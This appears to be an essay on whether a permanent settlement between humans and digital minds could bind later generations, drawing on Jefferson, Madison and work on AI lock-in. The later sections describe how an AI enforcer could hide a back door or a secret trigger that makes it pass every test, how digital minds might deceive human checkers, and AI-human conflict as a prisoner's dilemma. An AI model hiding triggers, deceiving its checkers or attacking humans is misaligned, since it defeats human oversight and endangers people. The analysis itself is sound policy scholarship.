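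Humanity also has no constitution to limit what a worldwide vote could decide, so the limits would have to come from somewhere else. The peremptory norms of international law are the nearest thing to an agreed list of them. They would rule out a settlement that made anyone a slave, but most of the difficult terms concern things people hold in common, such as the Moon or the atmosphere. Someone has to decide about these, and a large majority could more plausibly give up a claim to Mars than a minority's freedom of speech. Political rights are harder to classify, because each person holds a vote individually, but that vote gives them little power if everyone else has handed the government to a digital mind.

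### Opting out of a planetary settlement

In the Quebec case, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a democracy must consider dissenting voices and try to address them in its laws. Sometimes dissenters can also hold their own votes. Days before Quebec's 1995 vote, the Cree of northern Quebec held a referendum in which about 96% voted against being taken out of Canada. When the Jura region voted in 1974 to leave the Swiss canton of Bern, its southern districts held further votes and stayed in Bern. Moutier, a town in one of those districts, later voted to switch and joined the canton of Jura in January 2026.

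Individuals have had similar choices. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) let Germans living on land that passed to Poland keep German nationality, move to Germany and still own their houses and fields in Poland. Moving could be a heavy burden, but they had a country to move to, which objectors to a settlement covering the whole Earth would not.

People could still opt out of parts of a settlement. They could refuse to work for digital minds, use their currency or take disputes to their courts, and a district could keep human judges and police. But nobody could opt out of a decision about who controls the Sun's energy.

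Letting people opt out of a division of resources would create a different problem. Suppose every human began with an equal claim to the cosmos, and anyone who refused the 99.99% bargain kept theirs. A refuser would have a claim 10,000 times as large as a signer's, so nearly everyone would have a reason to refuse unless the claim was worthless without digital minds' cooperation. If refusers got nothing instead, many people might sign only because they feared poverty. The settlement could avoid both problems by paying everyone the same share, whether or not they agreed, and not treating those who accepted the money as having consented.

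Objectors might also ask for territory where humans governed themselves under the old rules. Granting this would respect their refusal better than claiming that all of humanity had agreed. But children born there would live under the old rules without having chosen them.

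## Can the living bind the unborn?

If a settlement lasts long enough, it will govern only people who had no vote on it. Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a letter from Paris on 6 September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. He wrote that nobody in Europe or America seemed to have asked whether one generation has a right to bind another.

*The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan 1993) calls much of Jefferson's letter commonplace for its time, and Locke had already written that a father's promises cannot bind his son. But *Whose constitution?* (Tremmel 2019) points out that Locke, Hobbes and Rousseau all treated the founding of a state as a one-time act. Jefferson asked what happens to the agreement after its makers die.

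### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Lechterman, 2023) explains that someone who holds land in usufruct may use it and keep what it produces, but may not diminish or destroy it. Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society. His children or creditors may receive it, but only because the law gives it to them, so he has no natural right to make the next holder pay his debts. Otherwise he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

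Jefferson then applies this to a whole generation, since a group's rights are only the sum of its members' rights. He imagines a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age together at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could take on debts lasting 34 years, and at 54 debts lasting one year. Society can order an heir to pay a dead person's debts, but no higher authority exists to order one generation to pay another's. Jefferson concludes that successive generations are like independent nations, with only the law of nature between them.

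Real generations overlap because people are born and die every day, so Jefferson let an obligation last until most of the adults alive at its signing had died. To calculate how long that would take, he used the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths by age and imagined a country where that many people were born each year and died at the ages in the table. It would have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

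People live longer now, so the same calculation for today's adults would give about 35 years. A digital mind might never die, so under Jefferson's rule a settlement could forever bind the digital minds who signed it but release the humans after about 35 years.

Jefferson imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the whole income from French land. In that case, he argued, the living French would not have to hand their country to the Genoese. He applied the same reasoning to hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies, and said that people who had paid for such privileges in good faith had bought "what the seller had no right to convey". Digital minds that had paid a fair price for everything beyond Earth might be in the same position as those buyers.

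On this argument, constitutions and laws also expire after 19 years, and enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". Jefferson anticipated the reply that later people can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because the people cannot all assemble, their representatives do not represent them equally, and factions and bribery get in the way. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, supports him with an example. If a foreign country declared its laws in force in the United States but let Americans repeal them by majority vote, Americans would still deny that the laws had any authority over them.

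### Madison, Burke and Paine

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790) that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that each renewal would stir up factions. If people failed to agree in time, they would be left without a lawful government until they did. The expiry of ordinary laws might be worse, because most property rights depend on them. Owners would fight with people who wanted property redistributed, and its value would fall as the expiry date approached. Madison accepted that political obstacles make bad laws hard to repeal, but pointed out that they would also make good laws hard to renew.

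On debts, Madison argued that nature gives the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and whoever enjoys the improvements should meet the obligations that come with them. A debt taken on to repel an invasion also benefits people not yet born, and Madison thought the national debt of the United States might be mainly for posterity's benefit. His only condition was that later generations should not owe more than they had received.

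This reasoning would support some settlements. If people avoided a war by letting digital minds use part of the Sahara for a century, it would be fair to expect their grandchildren to honour the agreement. The same reasoning gives less support to the 99.99% bargain. Nobody has improved the distant galaxies, so the people who signed would have no investment in them to weigh against the claims of later generations.

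Madison also thought society could not do without tacit consent. Like Locke, he based majority rule on an earlier agreement, which people born later never made. He argued that unless their silence counts as acceptance, every law would need fresh approval as new members came of age. This shows why a consent theory needs tacit consent, but it doesn't show that silence is consent. Hume's passenger was carried aboard asleep, and the ship's need for a captain doesn't give him any more choice. Madison still liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens, and said he would be glad to see the United States announce it.

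Edmund Burke and Thomas Paine argued publicly over the same question. In 1689 the English Parliament had submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities" to William and Mary for ever. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke cited this promise to deny that the English could choose and dismiss their kings, and described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could dispose of people who would live a hundred or a thousand years later. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies.

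Paine thought an old law stays in force because the living have not repealed it, and that this passes for consent. He did not want laws to expire, which puts him closer to Madison than to Jefferson. Burke's idea of a partnership between generations gives little support to a permanent sale, because he described the living as temporary possessors who have no right to waste the inheritance. Someone who agreed with Burke might keep a monarchy for centuries and still refuse to give up the solar system permanently.

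### Those who miss the vote and those who lose it

Agmon tests whether Jefferson's scheme achieves its own aim, that nobody should live under laws they haven't consented to. Suppose a country renews its constitution today and will vote again in 19 years. Someone who comes of age next year must wait 18 years for a say. Agmon calls the people who come of age between votes a "lost generation". In a worldwide vote, this group would include everyone now under 18.

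More frequent votes would shorten the wait, but Agmon thinks they would make the instability Madison feared more likely. Philosophers disagree about how serious that instability would be even with 19 years between votes. Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli expects violent political struggles and an end to long-term projects. Michael Otsuka is more optimistic, because simple majorities in the British and Israeli parliaments can already change basic laws but seldom make major reforms. Jefferson's scheme is more dangerous, however, because laws would lapse if nobody renewed them, whereas British and Israeli laws stay in force if parliament does nothing.

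The scheme also lacks the consent of outvoted people, since voting is not a promise to obey the winners. Agmon's example is Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces conquered his city in 1948, and who votes only to promote his interests. Jefferson could require a prior agreement to follow the majority, but people would have to accept it unanimously and renew it every 19 years.

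Tremmel replies that one lost generation is better than many, and that ordinary elections also leave out people who have just missed the voting age. Agmon considers a similar thought, that a state to which half the people have consented must be more legitimate than one to which nobody has. If ruling even one person without consent makes a state illegitimate, the two states are equally illegitimate. If the aim is to rule as few people as possible without consent, Jefferson's scheme is an improvement, but abolishing the state would be a bigger one.

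Few people would accept that conclusion, so there may be reasons for renewal other than consent. A regular vote gives the living equal power over the laws they live under, including those who lose the vote. Agmon objects that, if democracy is what makes a state legitimate, a constitution that sets up a democracy doesn't need renewing. But a democracy can have rules that its voters can't change, and equal votes on everything else give them no power over those rules.

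### Inherited rules and long commitments

The political theorist Stephen Holmes thinks Jefferson and Paine overlooked how much people need inherited rules to govern themselves. Voters cannot decide anything until someone has settled who may vote, when they vote and how officials count the ballots. Grammar also limits what people can say, but they could say very little without it. A generation that inherits a working constitution can spend its time on other problems. The political scientist Michael Rose likewise holds that constitutions provide what democratic self-government requires.

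This is a good defence of election rules and free speech, which give later people the means to make their own decisions. It doesn't extend to a clause that gives away territory such as the Moon, because elections don't depend on such a clause. Nor does it show that useful rules must be hard to change. The founders of a state bind other people, unlike Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens.

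The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld offers a different defence in *Freedom and Time* (2001), arguing that self-government happens over time, through making commitments and keeping them. Someone who did only what she felt like at each moment could hardly write a book or bring up a child, and would be no freer for it. A people can likewise govern itself by holding to its constitution when the current majority would prefer not to.

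Rubenfeld's account requires a people that remains the same while all its members are replaced. Many Americans regard the constitution of 1787 as their own, although its makers excluded women and enslaved people from the decision. Humanity has no comparable history of shared commitments, and Collins denies that humanity is an agent that could make them. If a settlement were its first commitment, later people would have little reason to see themselves and the signers as the same people.

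### Can the dead rule anyone?

Some philosophers think the dead-hand problem, the objection that the dead rule the living, rests on a mistake. Beckman argued in 2013 that "only the future can enforce the law on the future" (quoted in Gosseries 2021, *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*). On his view, a law applies only as long as the government in power upholds it, and later people are free to change what they inherit.

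Gosseries reaches a similar conclusion by comparing later generations with foreign countries. France can make it a crime for its citizens to do something abroad, and can punish offenders when they come home or seize houses they own in France. No one can enforce laws this way across time, because future offenders cannot travel back to today's courts and today's police cannot travel forward. If Armenian law now required a special commemoration in 2115, Armenians in 2114 could abolish the duty and nobody from the present could stop them. Gosseries takes ruling to mean both issuing rules and enforcing them. People can therefore rule younger people whose lives overlap with theirs, but can only leave rules to those born after their deaths.

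If the living cannot rule people born after their deaths, the all-subjected principle gives those people no claim to a say in a settlement. Gosseries thinks this counts against the principle. The living can constrain future people without ruling them. Destroying an island, for example, keeps people off it more reliably than a law against landing there. It would be odd to require democratic legitimacy for a rule about the colour of future ice cream but not for a decision that risked human extinction.

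Beckman (2016) argues in *Power and future people's freedom* that today's greenhouse gas emissions can hurt future people without dominating them. Gosseries has since held in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* that present decisions do govern future people. Beckman (2025) disputes this in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*.

### The Mediated Subjection View

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can rule people whose lives never overlapped with theirs, as long as living officials act on behalf of the dead. They call this the Mediated Subjection View.

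They begin by distinguishing rule from influence. Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, and it is now so common that switching would cost too much, even if another layout were more efficient. Sholes limited later typists' choices, but he gave them no orders, so they are not under his rule. Old patent laws that happened to hold back new technology in the 2000s likewise influenced later people without ruling them.

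Patty, by contrast, works for a large corporation whose senior managers let staff use the bathroom only during scheduled breaks. Her line manager passes on the rule and enforces it. Patty is under the senior managers' authority even if she has never met them, because her line manager treats their instructions as reasons to act and can make her comply.

Magaña and González-Ricoy think American judges stand in a similar relation to the people who wrote the Constitution in 1787. Supreme Court justices often refer to the founders' intentions, and generally keep to the founders' terms even when they don't. On the Mediated Subjection View, a past generation subjects a later one to its rule if three conditions hold:

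- The past generation tried to guide later people's behaviour through legal rules.
- Later officials accept those rules as reasons for action and follow them.
- Those officials have the power to enforce the rules, by coercion if necessary.

The officials can follow a constitution without admiring its founders. A judge may do so out of habit or to keep her job, just as an executor may carry out the will of someone she disliked. Founders bind later generations more strongly when their constitution is precise, hard to amend and read according to their intentions, and more weakly when judges adapt its broad principles to new circumstances. The constitution stops binding later generations if a revolution replaces the legal order.

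Beckman objects that the living could stop obeying inherited laws at any time. Magaña and González-Ricoy reply that all the line managers in a company could ignore head office too, but head office has authority until they do. Inherited laws also become harder to replace the longer people rely on them, and anyone who wants a replacement has to agree on it with others.

The next objection draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that laws are valid if they meet standards that officials accept, which he called the rule of recognition. Dead officials cannot accept anything, so it seems that the living decide which laws count. Magaña and González-Ricoy agree, but point out that living officials may accept a standard that requires every law to conform to the US Constitution, which was written in 1787. This also explains why people can be subject to the laws of earlier generations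 but not later ones, since a modern judge could follow the Code of Hammurabi but a Babylonian judge could not have followed modern law.

Gosseries's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because the dead cannot arrest anyone. Magaña and González-Ricoy reply that enforcement also includes deciding what the law forbids, how judges should read it and what the police may do, and that people can settle all this before they die. Unlike senior managers, dead founders cannot dismiss an official who disobeys, so the official is a less reliable intermediary. But she is still an intermediary, as an executor is after the person who made the will has died.

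The last objection is that people who do not exist have no legal obligations. It would be absurd to say that the unborn obey today's laws by not being born, or that a sleeping baby is complying with the tax code. The Mediated Subjection View avoids this objection because, on this view, people become subject to old laws only after they are born, through officials living at the same time.

The two sides agree on most of the facts: living officials enforce the law, they could stop, and stopping may have bad consequences. They disagree partly about what to call this, but the disagreement is more substantive when many of the living want a change. If 60% of voters want to repeal a clause and judges uphold it because a convention two centuries ago required a larger majority, it is hard to say that the living are just following their own law. If 60% is enough to repeal the clause and nobody tries,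 Beckman's description seems better. By this standard, humans who could not change a settlement they lived under would be ruled by the dead people who wrote it, perhaps even more so if the enforcers were AIs that did not die.

However, some of the largest effects of a settlement would not involve ruling anyone. If its signers gave away everything beyond Earth, people born later might receive no orders, but they would have lost most of the universe, much as the typists lost a better keyboard.

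### Expiry dates, conventions and amendments

Few founders have followed Jefferson's advice. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai surveyed 735 past and present constitutions. Tremmel reports that none of them made its whole text unchangeable, but 28% made some provisions permanently unchangeable. Since the Second World War, fewer than 30% of such clauses have concerned basic rights. They more often protect a form of government. Over a hundred constitutions protect a republic, and some protect a monarchy.

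There are three main ways to give later people more control:

| Remedy | What happens if nobody acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause (an expiry date) | The terms lapse | There may be a period with no terms in force |
| Periodic convention or commission | The terms continue | People reopen old conflicts, perhaps without changing anything |
| Easier amendment | The terms continue | Everyone can rely on the terms less |

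A sunset clause is the most effective way to free later people from terms they hate, but when the settlement expired, humans would also lose their guaranteed share and have to bargain again with much stronger digital minds. To get better terms, the digital minds might only have to wait for the settlement to expire.

Leases of territory carry a similar risk. In 1898 Britain leased the New Territories, most of Hong Kong's land, from China for 99 years. It returned them in 1997, along with Hong Kong Island, even though China had ceded the island permanently in 1842. The colony could not easily have managed without the leased land, and by then China was strong enough to insist on the return of both. If China had become weaker over those 99 years, the expiry date might have done much less to secure the return of the leased land.

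Tremmel prefers commissions that meet at fixed intervals and propose changes to particular clauses. The rest of the constitution stays in force, which avoids the interregnum Madison warned about. Fourteen American states do something similar by regularly asking voters whether to call a convention. With an interval of about 25 years, most people would have more than one chance to take part. Such commissions would give every generation a chance to complain about a settlement, but if changes needed the digital minds' agreement, those minds could refuse every change.

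Making a settlement easier to amend runs into the same difficulty. Cuba leased Guantánamo Bay to the United States in 1903, and a 1934 treaty keeps the lease in force until both governments agree to end it or the Americans leave. Cuba's government has demanded the base back for more than sixty years. It can propose an amendment at any time, but the United States can keep the base by doing nothing.

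Humans could avoid Cuba's position if they had the right to withdraw without the digital minds' consent. But they might then accept payment for a concession and later take the concession back. Digital minds would expect this and offer less. Madison similarly expected property to lose value when the law protecting it was about to lapse. It might work better to let humans withdraw if they gave long notice and repaid part of what they had received.

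Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2017) presents differing views on how hard amendment should be, but all its contributors want to put some matters beyond a simple majority, and none favours permanent clauses. One contributor, Richard Albert, would let founders mark certain values as especially important while leaving later generations a very difficult way to change them. A similar rule could suit a settlement with digital minds if the difficulty came from needing broad human support rather than the other side's permission.

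### Protecting an inheritance and spending it

A permanent decision binds later people whether it protects them, as a ban on slavery would, or takes something from them, as a sale of Antarctica would. González-Ricoy, in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism*, examines constitutional provisions that protect later generations. According to Intergenerational Justice Review's *Editorial* (2016), he thinks that ancestors constraining their descendants is a considerably smaller problem when a provision serves the descendants' interests. Gallarati, in *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, reports that more than 80 constitutions refer to future generations or to preserving natural resources for them.

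Protection can still restrict the people it is for. Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions double-edged swords because stronger guarantees for later people also leave them less free to choose their own rules. For example, a clause that reserved the Moon as a wilderness would stop the living from spoiling it, but might stop people in 2300 from mining it to prevent a famine. They could fix that mistake by changing the clause, but they could not restore the wilderness if someone had already mined it.

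Germany's Constitutional Court considered this kind of loss in March 2021. It held that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights because the emissions it allowed before 2030 would leave very few options for reducing them afterwards. The young people among the complainants objected that others would have used up most of the permitted emissions by the 2030s, not that parliament had issued orders for that decade.

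Jefferson and Madison argued mainly about debts and laws, which later people can repudiate or repeal if they accept the consequences. *Our Posterity* (2026) points out that neither of them imagined one generation could damage nature beyond repair. A settlement with digital minds could also be irreversible, since someone born in 2200 could not take back a star system that digital minds had occupied for a century unless those minds chose to leave.

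The 99.99% bargain would guarantee later humans their small share and give up their claim to everything else. The signers could entrench the guarantee but grant the rest in stages or for limited periods. Later people would then keep their guaranteed share and could reconsider at least some of what was granted. This is also closer to Jefferson's principle, because someone who holds property in usufruct may let others use it for a time but may not sell it.

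Digital minds might reject such terms, especially if they could take the resources anyway. Giving up part of the inheritance might then be the only way to save any of it, and Madison's argument about debts incurred to repel an invasion would apply. The signers would have a good reason to make the grant, but they would still need to show that a smaller or shorter one would not have been enough.

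## What changes when the enforcer never dies?

On the Mediated Subjection View, dead founders rule only through living officials, who have never been fully reliable. Officials die, read old words in new ways, refuse orders or lose power, so constitutions have often come to bind people less without anyone amending them. If a digital mind enforced a settlement, or was only the other party to it, people would lose some of these ways out.

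When officials die, their successors bring new opinions. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Death may therefore matter less than it seems, because so many rulers lose power for other reasons first. A digital mind would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

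A digital mind's long life would matter even if humans ran every court and police force. In a 1903 treaty, Panama granted the United States control of the Canal Zone "in perpetuity". Panamanians came to resent the grant, and in 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the canal by the end of 1999. The Senate approved the change with one vote to spare. By then the men who had negotiated the original treaty were long dead, and their successors saw it differently. Digital minds that had signed a settlement might still be there 74 years later and hold the same opinion of it.

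Courts can also change what a rule means. In 1896 the US Supreme Court allowed states to segregate railway carriages by race, and in 1954, applying the same constitutional clause, it forbade them to segregate schools. An AI enforcer could prevent such shifts by restarting a stored copy of the AI that first learned what the rules meant. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Any mistake the founders made about what their own principles meant could then last as long as the principles did.

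Some officials disobey. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. Governments fall when enough soldiers and police act like Jäger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime with loyal AIs would not need human supporters, and that a rebellion without defectors would fail if the gap in power were large enough. Outsiders ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a settlement covering the planet would leave no country outside it to intervene.

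Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that founders could make an institution safe from revolt and still let people change it by voting. But the founders would have to get the voting rule right the first time. An enforcer loyal to the Articles of Confederation would have stopped the delegates in Philadelphia from getting around the rule that every state had to approve amendments.

### How an institution could last a million years

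In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution would have to preserve information about its goal, act on it faithfully and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting the institution. An AGI need not have experiences or interests of its own, so an enforcer might not be a digital mind.

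Written constitutions preserve information poorly, because once the drafters die, nobody can ask them about cases they didn't foresee. An institution could instead store whole minds that understood its goal and could judge new cases. Computers can also correct errors in stored minds by comparing copies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that damage has changed a given digit in any one copy since the last check. If errors are independent and each check restores whatever most copies agree on, the chance of restoring the wrong digit is about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in 80 million with nine. If the copies were kept far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

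Acting on the goal is harder, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, since human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods to check them. AI systems might also drift from their goals as they learned about the world. The institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and present difficult cases to several copies in different ways to see whether they agreed.

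If some argument kept causing disagreement, a cautious institution could stop its AIs from hearing it. The institution could even halt progress in philosophy or technology. This would be a serious loss for people living under a settlement, because a petition arguing that the terms were unjust might be the kind of argument the enforcer's designers had taught it to avoid.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could prevent disruption if it already had uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run far more loyal AIs than there are humans, enough to assign one to watch each person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission. The institution could also survive the dark years after an asteroid strike or a huge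 volcanic eruption if it had energy sources that did not depend on sunlight.

These claims concern what is feasible, not what people will choose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about information and disruption solid, but are less certain about faithful action because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since an institution could last that long by letting almost nothing change. Over much longer periods, it might encounter aliens or unexpected physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

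The assumption that a single institution is dominant would not hold in a settlement where humans and digital minds both kept strong forces. MacAskill suggests that two countries could still make a treaty last indefinitely if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Such an arrangement depends mostly on verification, which is difficult when one side understands AI much better than the other.

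### Ten years at a time

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for much of civilisation's future and predictably make that future better or worse. These effects can occur without anyone fixing every detail in advance. Dividing up the stars could have such an effect even if their owners later traded some of them, because the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

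Rulers could also make their power permanent in stages. In MacAskill's example, a world government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even with a 10% chance of failing at each stage, such a government would have about a 17% chance of lasting a million years, because it would need to get through only seventeen stages. A temporary settlement could become permanent in the same way if the stronger side used each term to improve its position for the next.

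Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected to an earlier version of this view. He argued that one power would have to take over everywhere and keep its values stable, and that the only scenario MacAskill offered that came close was a single AI rapidly outgrowing all its rivals. Hanson doubts this will happen. He also expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would not help anyone living under a bad settlement before then.

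MacAskill's later essay partly answers Hanson by describing how several powers could each hold their own territory forever, provided that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection took over. That would depend on how strong the defender's advantage was. MacAskill accepts that every such advantage so far, such as that of castles or trenches, has been temporary.

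Little else in history supports permanence, since almost everything has changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with future stability, but not that history has anything like a slot to settle in. The better evidence is that specific causes of change, such as ageing and unreliable officials, might disappear.

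### If the signers stop dying

Humans might stop ageing too. MacAskill expects that AGI could lead to medicine that greatly extends human life or removes its biological limits. Jefferson's 19-year interval would then become far longer, because it ends only when half the adults alive at the signing have died. If people died only from accidents, and each had a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in any year, the interval would last nearly 1,400 years. If they could restore themselves from backups, it might never end.

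The signers would have no complaint about living under terms they had accepted, but people born later would. If nobody died and the adult population grew by 1% a year, people who had never signed would outnumber the signers after about 70 years. A better version of Jefferson's rule would count new adults as well as deaths, and let the terms lapse once the signers were a minority of living adults.

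Even then, the founders would be alive, experienced and probably rich. Paine complained about people who governed from beyond the grave. Founders who never died could also vote, own property and campaign against every proposal to change what they had agreed.

### How to trust a treaty bot

A treaty bot would be useful when neither party trusted the other to keep its word. For many agreements, it would need to be at least as capable as a human to judge whether someone had broken the terms. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways distrustful parties might come to trust such a bot.

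The two sides could build the enforcer together and make its workings clear to both. This fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson explained how to alter a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into instructions for a machine, so that it secretly added a back door to other programs. Someone could read the source code of the compiler and those programs without finding anything wrong.

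Testing the finished bot would not solve the problem, because it could pass every test and still betray humans later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an AI might misbehave only when it sees something its testers cannot produce. For example, digital minds could multiply two enormous secret primes and build the bot to obey them whenever someone showed it the original pair. Anyone could check a pair by multiplying the numbers, but human testers would have no practical way of finding it.

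Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. Humans would not have to search for tricks in a digital mind's work, and digital minds could presumably find any tricks in the humans' work. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if the less skilled side can't build a capable enough bot. A digital mind that found a weakness humans had left by accident could also approve the design and exploit the weakness later.

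Humans could ask other digital minds to check the bot, preferably ones with different makers and something to gain from exposing a fault. That would help unless the checkers had a common interest in deceiving humans. The best time to build a treaty bot may therefore be early, while people can still understand the systems involved. But an early bot might later be too weak to restrain much more advanced digital minds, and if it were upgraded, people would have to work out again whether they could trust it.

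### The revocability dilemma

Even a trustworthy enforcer has to know whether the parties may leave the settlement. If humans can withdraw at any time, digital minds have no security and little reason to give up anything in return for a promise. But if humans can't, later generations must live under terms they had no say in.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why insecure promises could be dangerous. Their argument is about how AI systems with goals of their own would behave, whether or not those systems have experiences. They start from current law, under which AI systems are property and their owners may delete or reprogram them. Each side can try to disable the other permanently or leave it alone, with these illustrative payoffs:

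| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the best total, but each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 instead of nothing. The same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and end up worse off than in peace, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

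A law against deleting AIs might not help. In the model, exploited AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans will prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone only if humans keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with a total of 5,000 but not with 3,999. Humans would also pay for the protection, so AIs would expect them to abandon it when it became expensive. Humans might even attack early, while they could still win, if they expected AIs to grow stronger.

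The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to fight. If one of them broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case and nobody left to bring it. A worldwide settlement would have the same weakness unless something else kept both sides to it.

Salib and Goldstein think ordinary trade could do that. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, so that an AI could exchange a vaccine for computing power. A court can enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Neither side needs to trust the other's goodwill, because each would lose future trade by starting a war.

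The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That holds only if the sides discount future trades very little. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total value of any number of trades could not exceed 3,000. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in their model, since neither side wants to be the only peaceful one.

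Humans must also have something to sell, and they might even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour. Similarly, AIs short of computer chips could pay humans to maintain their machines. But if the AIs were short of energy, feeding the humans might use more energy than their work was worth. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for AIs so powerful that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. A settlement meant to last for ever would probably have to work for such AIs too.

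They also consider the worry that AI rights would be impossible to take back, and reply that humans would probably unite to override those rights if AIs did something terrible. This may reassure humans, but AIs need to believe that the rights will last. Humans can keep this safeguard and AIs can still trust their rights if humans revoke them only after a serious breach. But frightened people might punish every digital mind for what one of them had done.

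### Fixed terms, paid exits and joint amendment

A settlement that expired after a hundred years would give later humans a fresh choice, but a known end date can undermine cooperation. In the last round of trade, neither side has future trade to lose, so each expects the other to attack. Each then has a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace emerges in their model only if nobody knows how many rounds there will be.

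Real parties don't always reason this way. Britain and China kept trading through the last years of the Hong Kong lease, largely because they expected to keep dealing with each other afterwards. A rolling term would reduce the risk further. The settlement could always have fifty years left, with a year added every year unless one side gave notice. Digital minds could then plan ahead, and no generation of humans would have to wait for a date that its ancestors had chosen. Once either side gave notice, though, the settlement would again have a known end date.

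Another option is to let humans leave if they pay. Contract law often works this way, since courts usually make whoever breaks a contract pay what the other side would have gained from it. This could work for a single grant, such as a mining district on Mars, where humans could pay for the equipment and the cost of moving it. But humans couldn't afford to leave the whole 99.99% bargain, because they would own 0.01% of everything and owe up to 9,999 times that.

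The price of leaving a settlement can also bind later generations. In 1825, with French warships off its coast, Haiti agreed to pay 150 million francs for recognition of the independence it had already won. France later reduced the sum, but Haitians finished repaying the related loans only in 1947. A fair exit clause would need to limit how much one generation could commit the next to pay.

If changes required both sides to agree, neither could surprise the other, but later humans could be stuck with terms they rejected, as Cuba is with the Guantánamo lease. Unlike Cuba, they couldn't even hope that a new generation on the other side would be more willing to change them. Dividing up the power to amend could reduce this problem. For example, humans alone could change how they governed themselves, while changing a border would require both sides to agree. An arbitrator could settle deadlocks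 over these joint decisions, if the sides could find one that both trusted more than they trusted each other.

### Permanence as protection

Humans may need terms nobody can change more than digital minds do. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might happen much more often in a society of fast digital minds. If those minds thought 1,000 times faster than people do and had an upheaval every fifty subjective years, humans would live through one every 18 days. Human savings and legal rights would be unlikely to survive many upheavals without extremely stable protection.

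A right to withdraw would be worth little to people in a weak position, because leaving the settlement would also mean losing its guarantees. They might reasonably choose a small share that digital minds could never take away over a larger one that could be renegotiated. Their grandchildren might well be grateful for that choice, even though they never consented to it.

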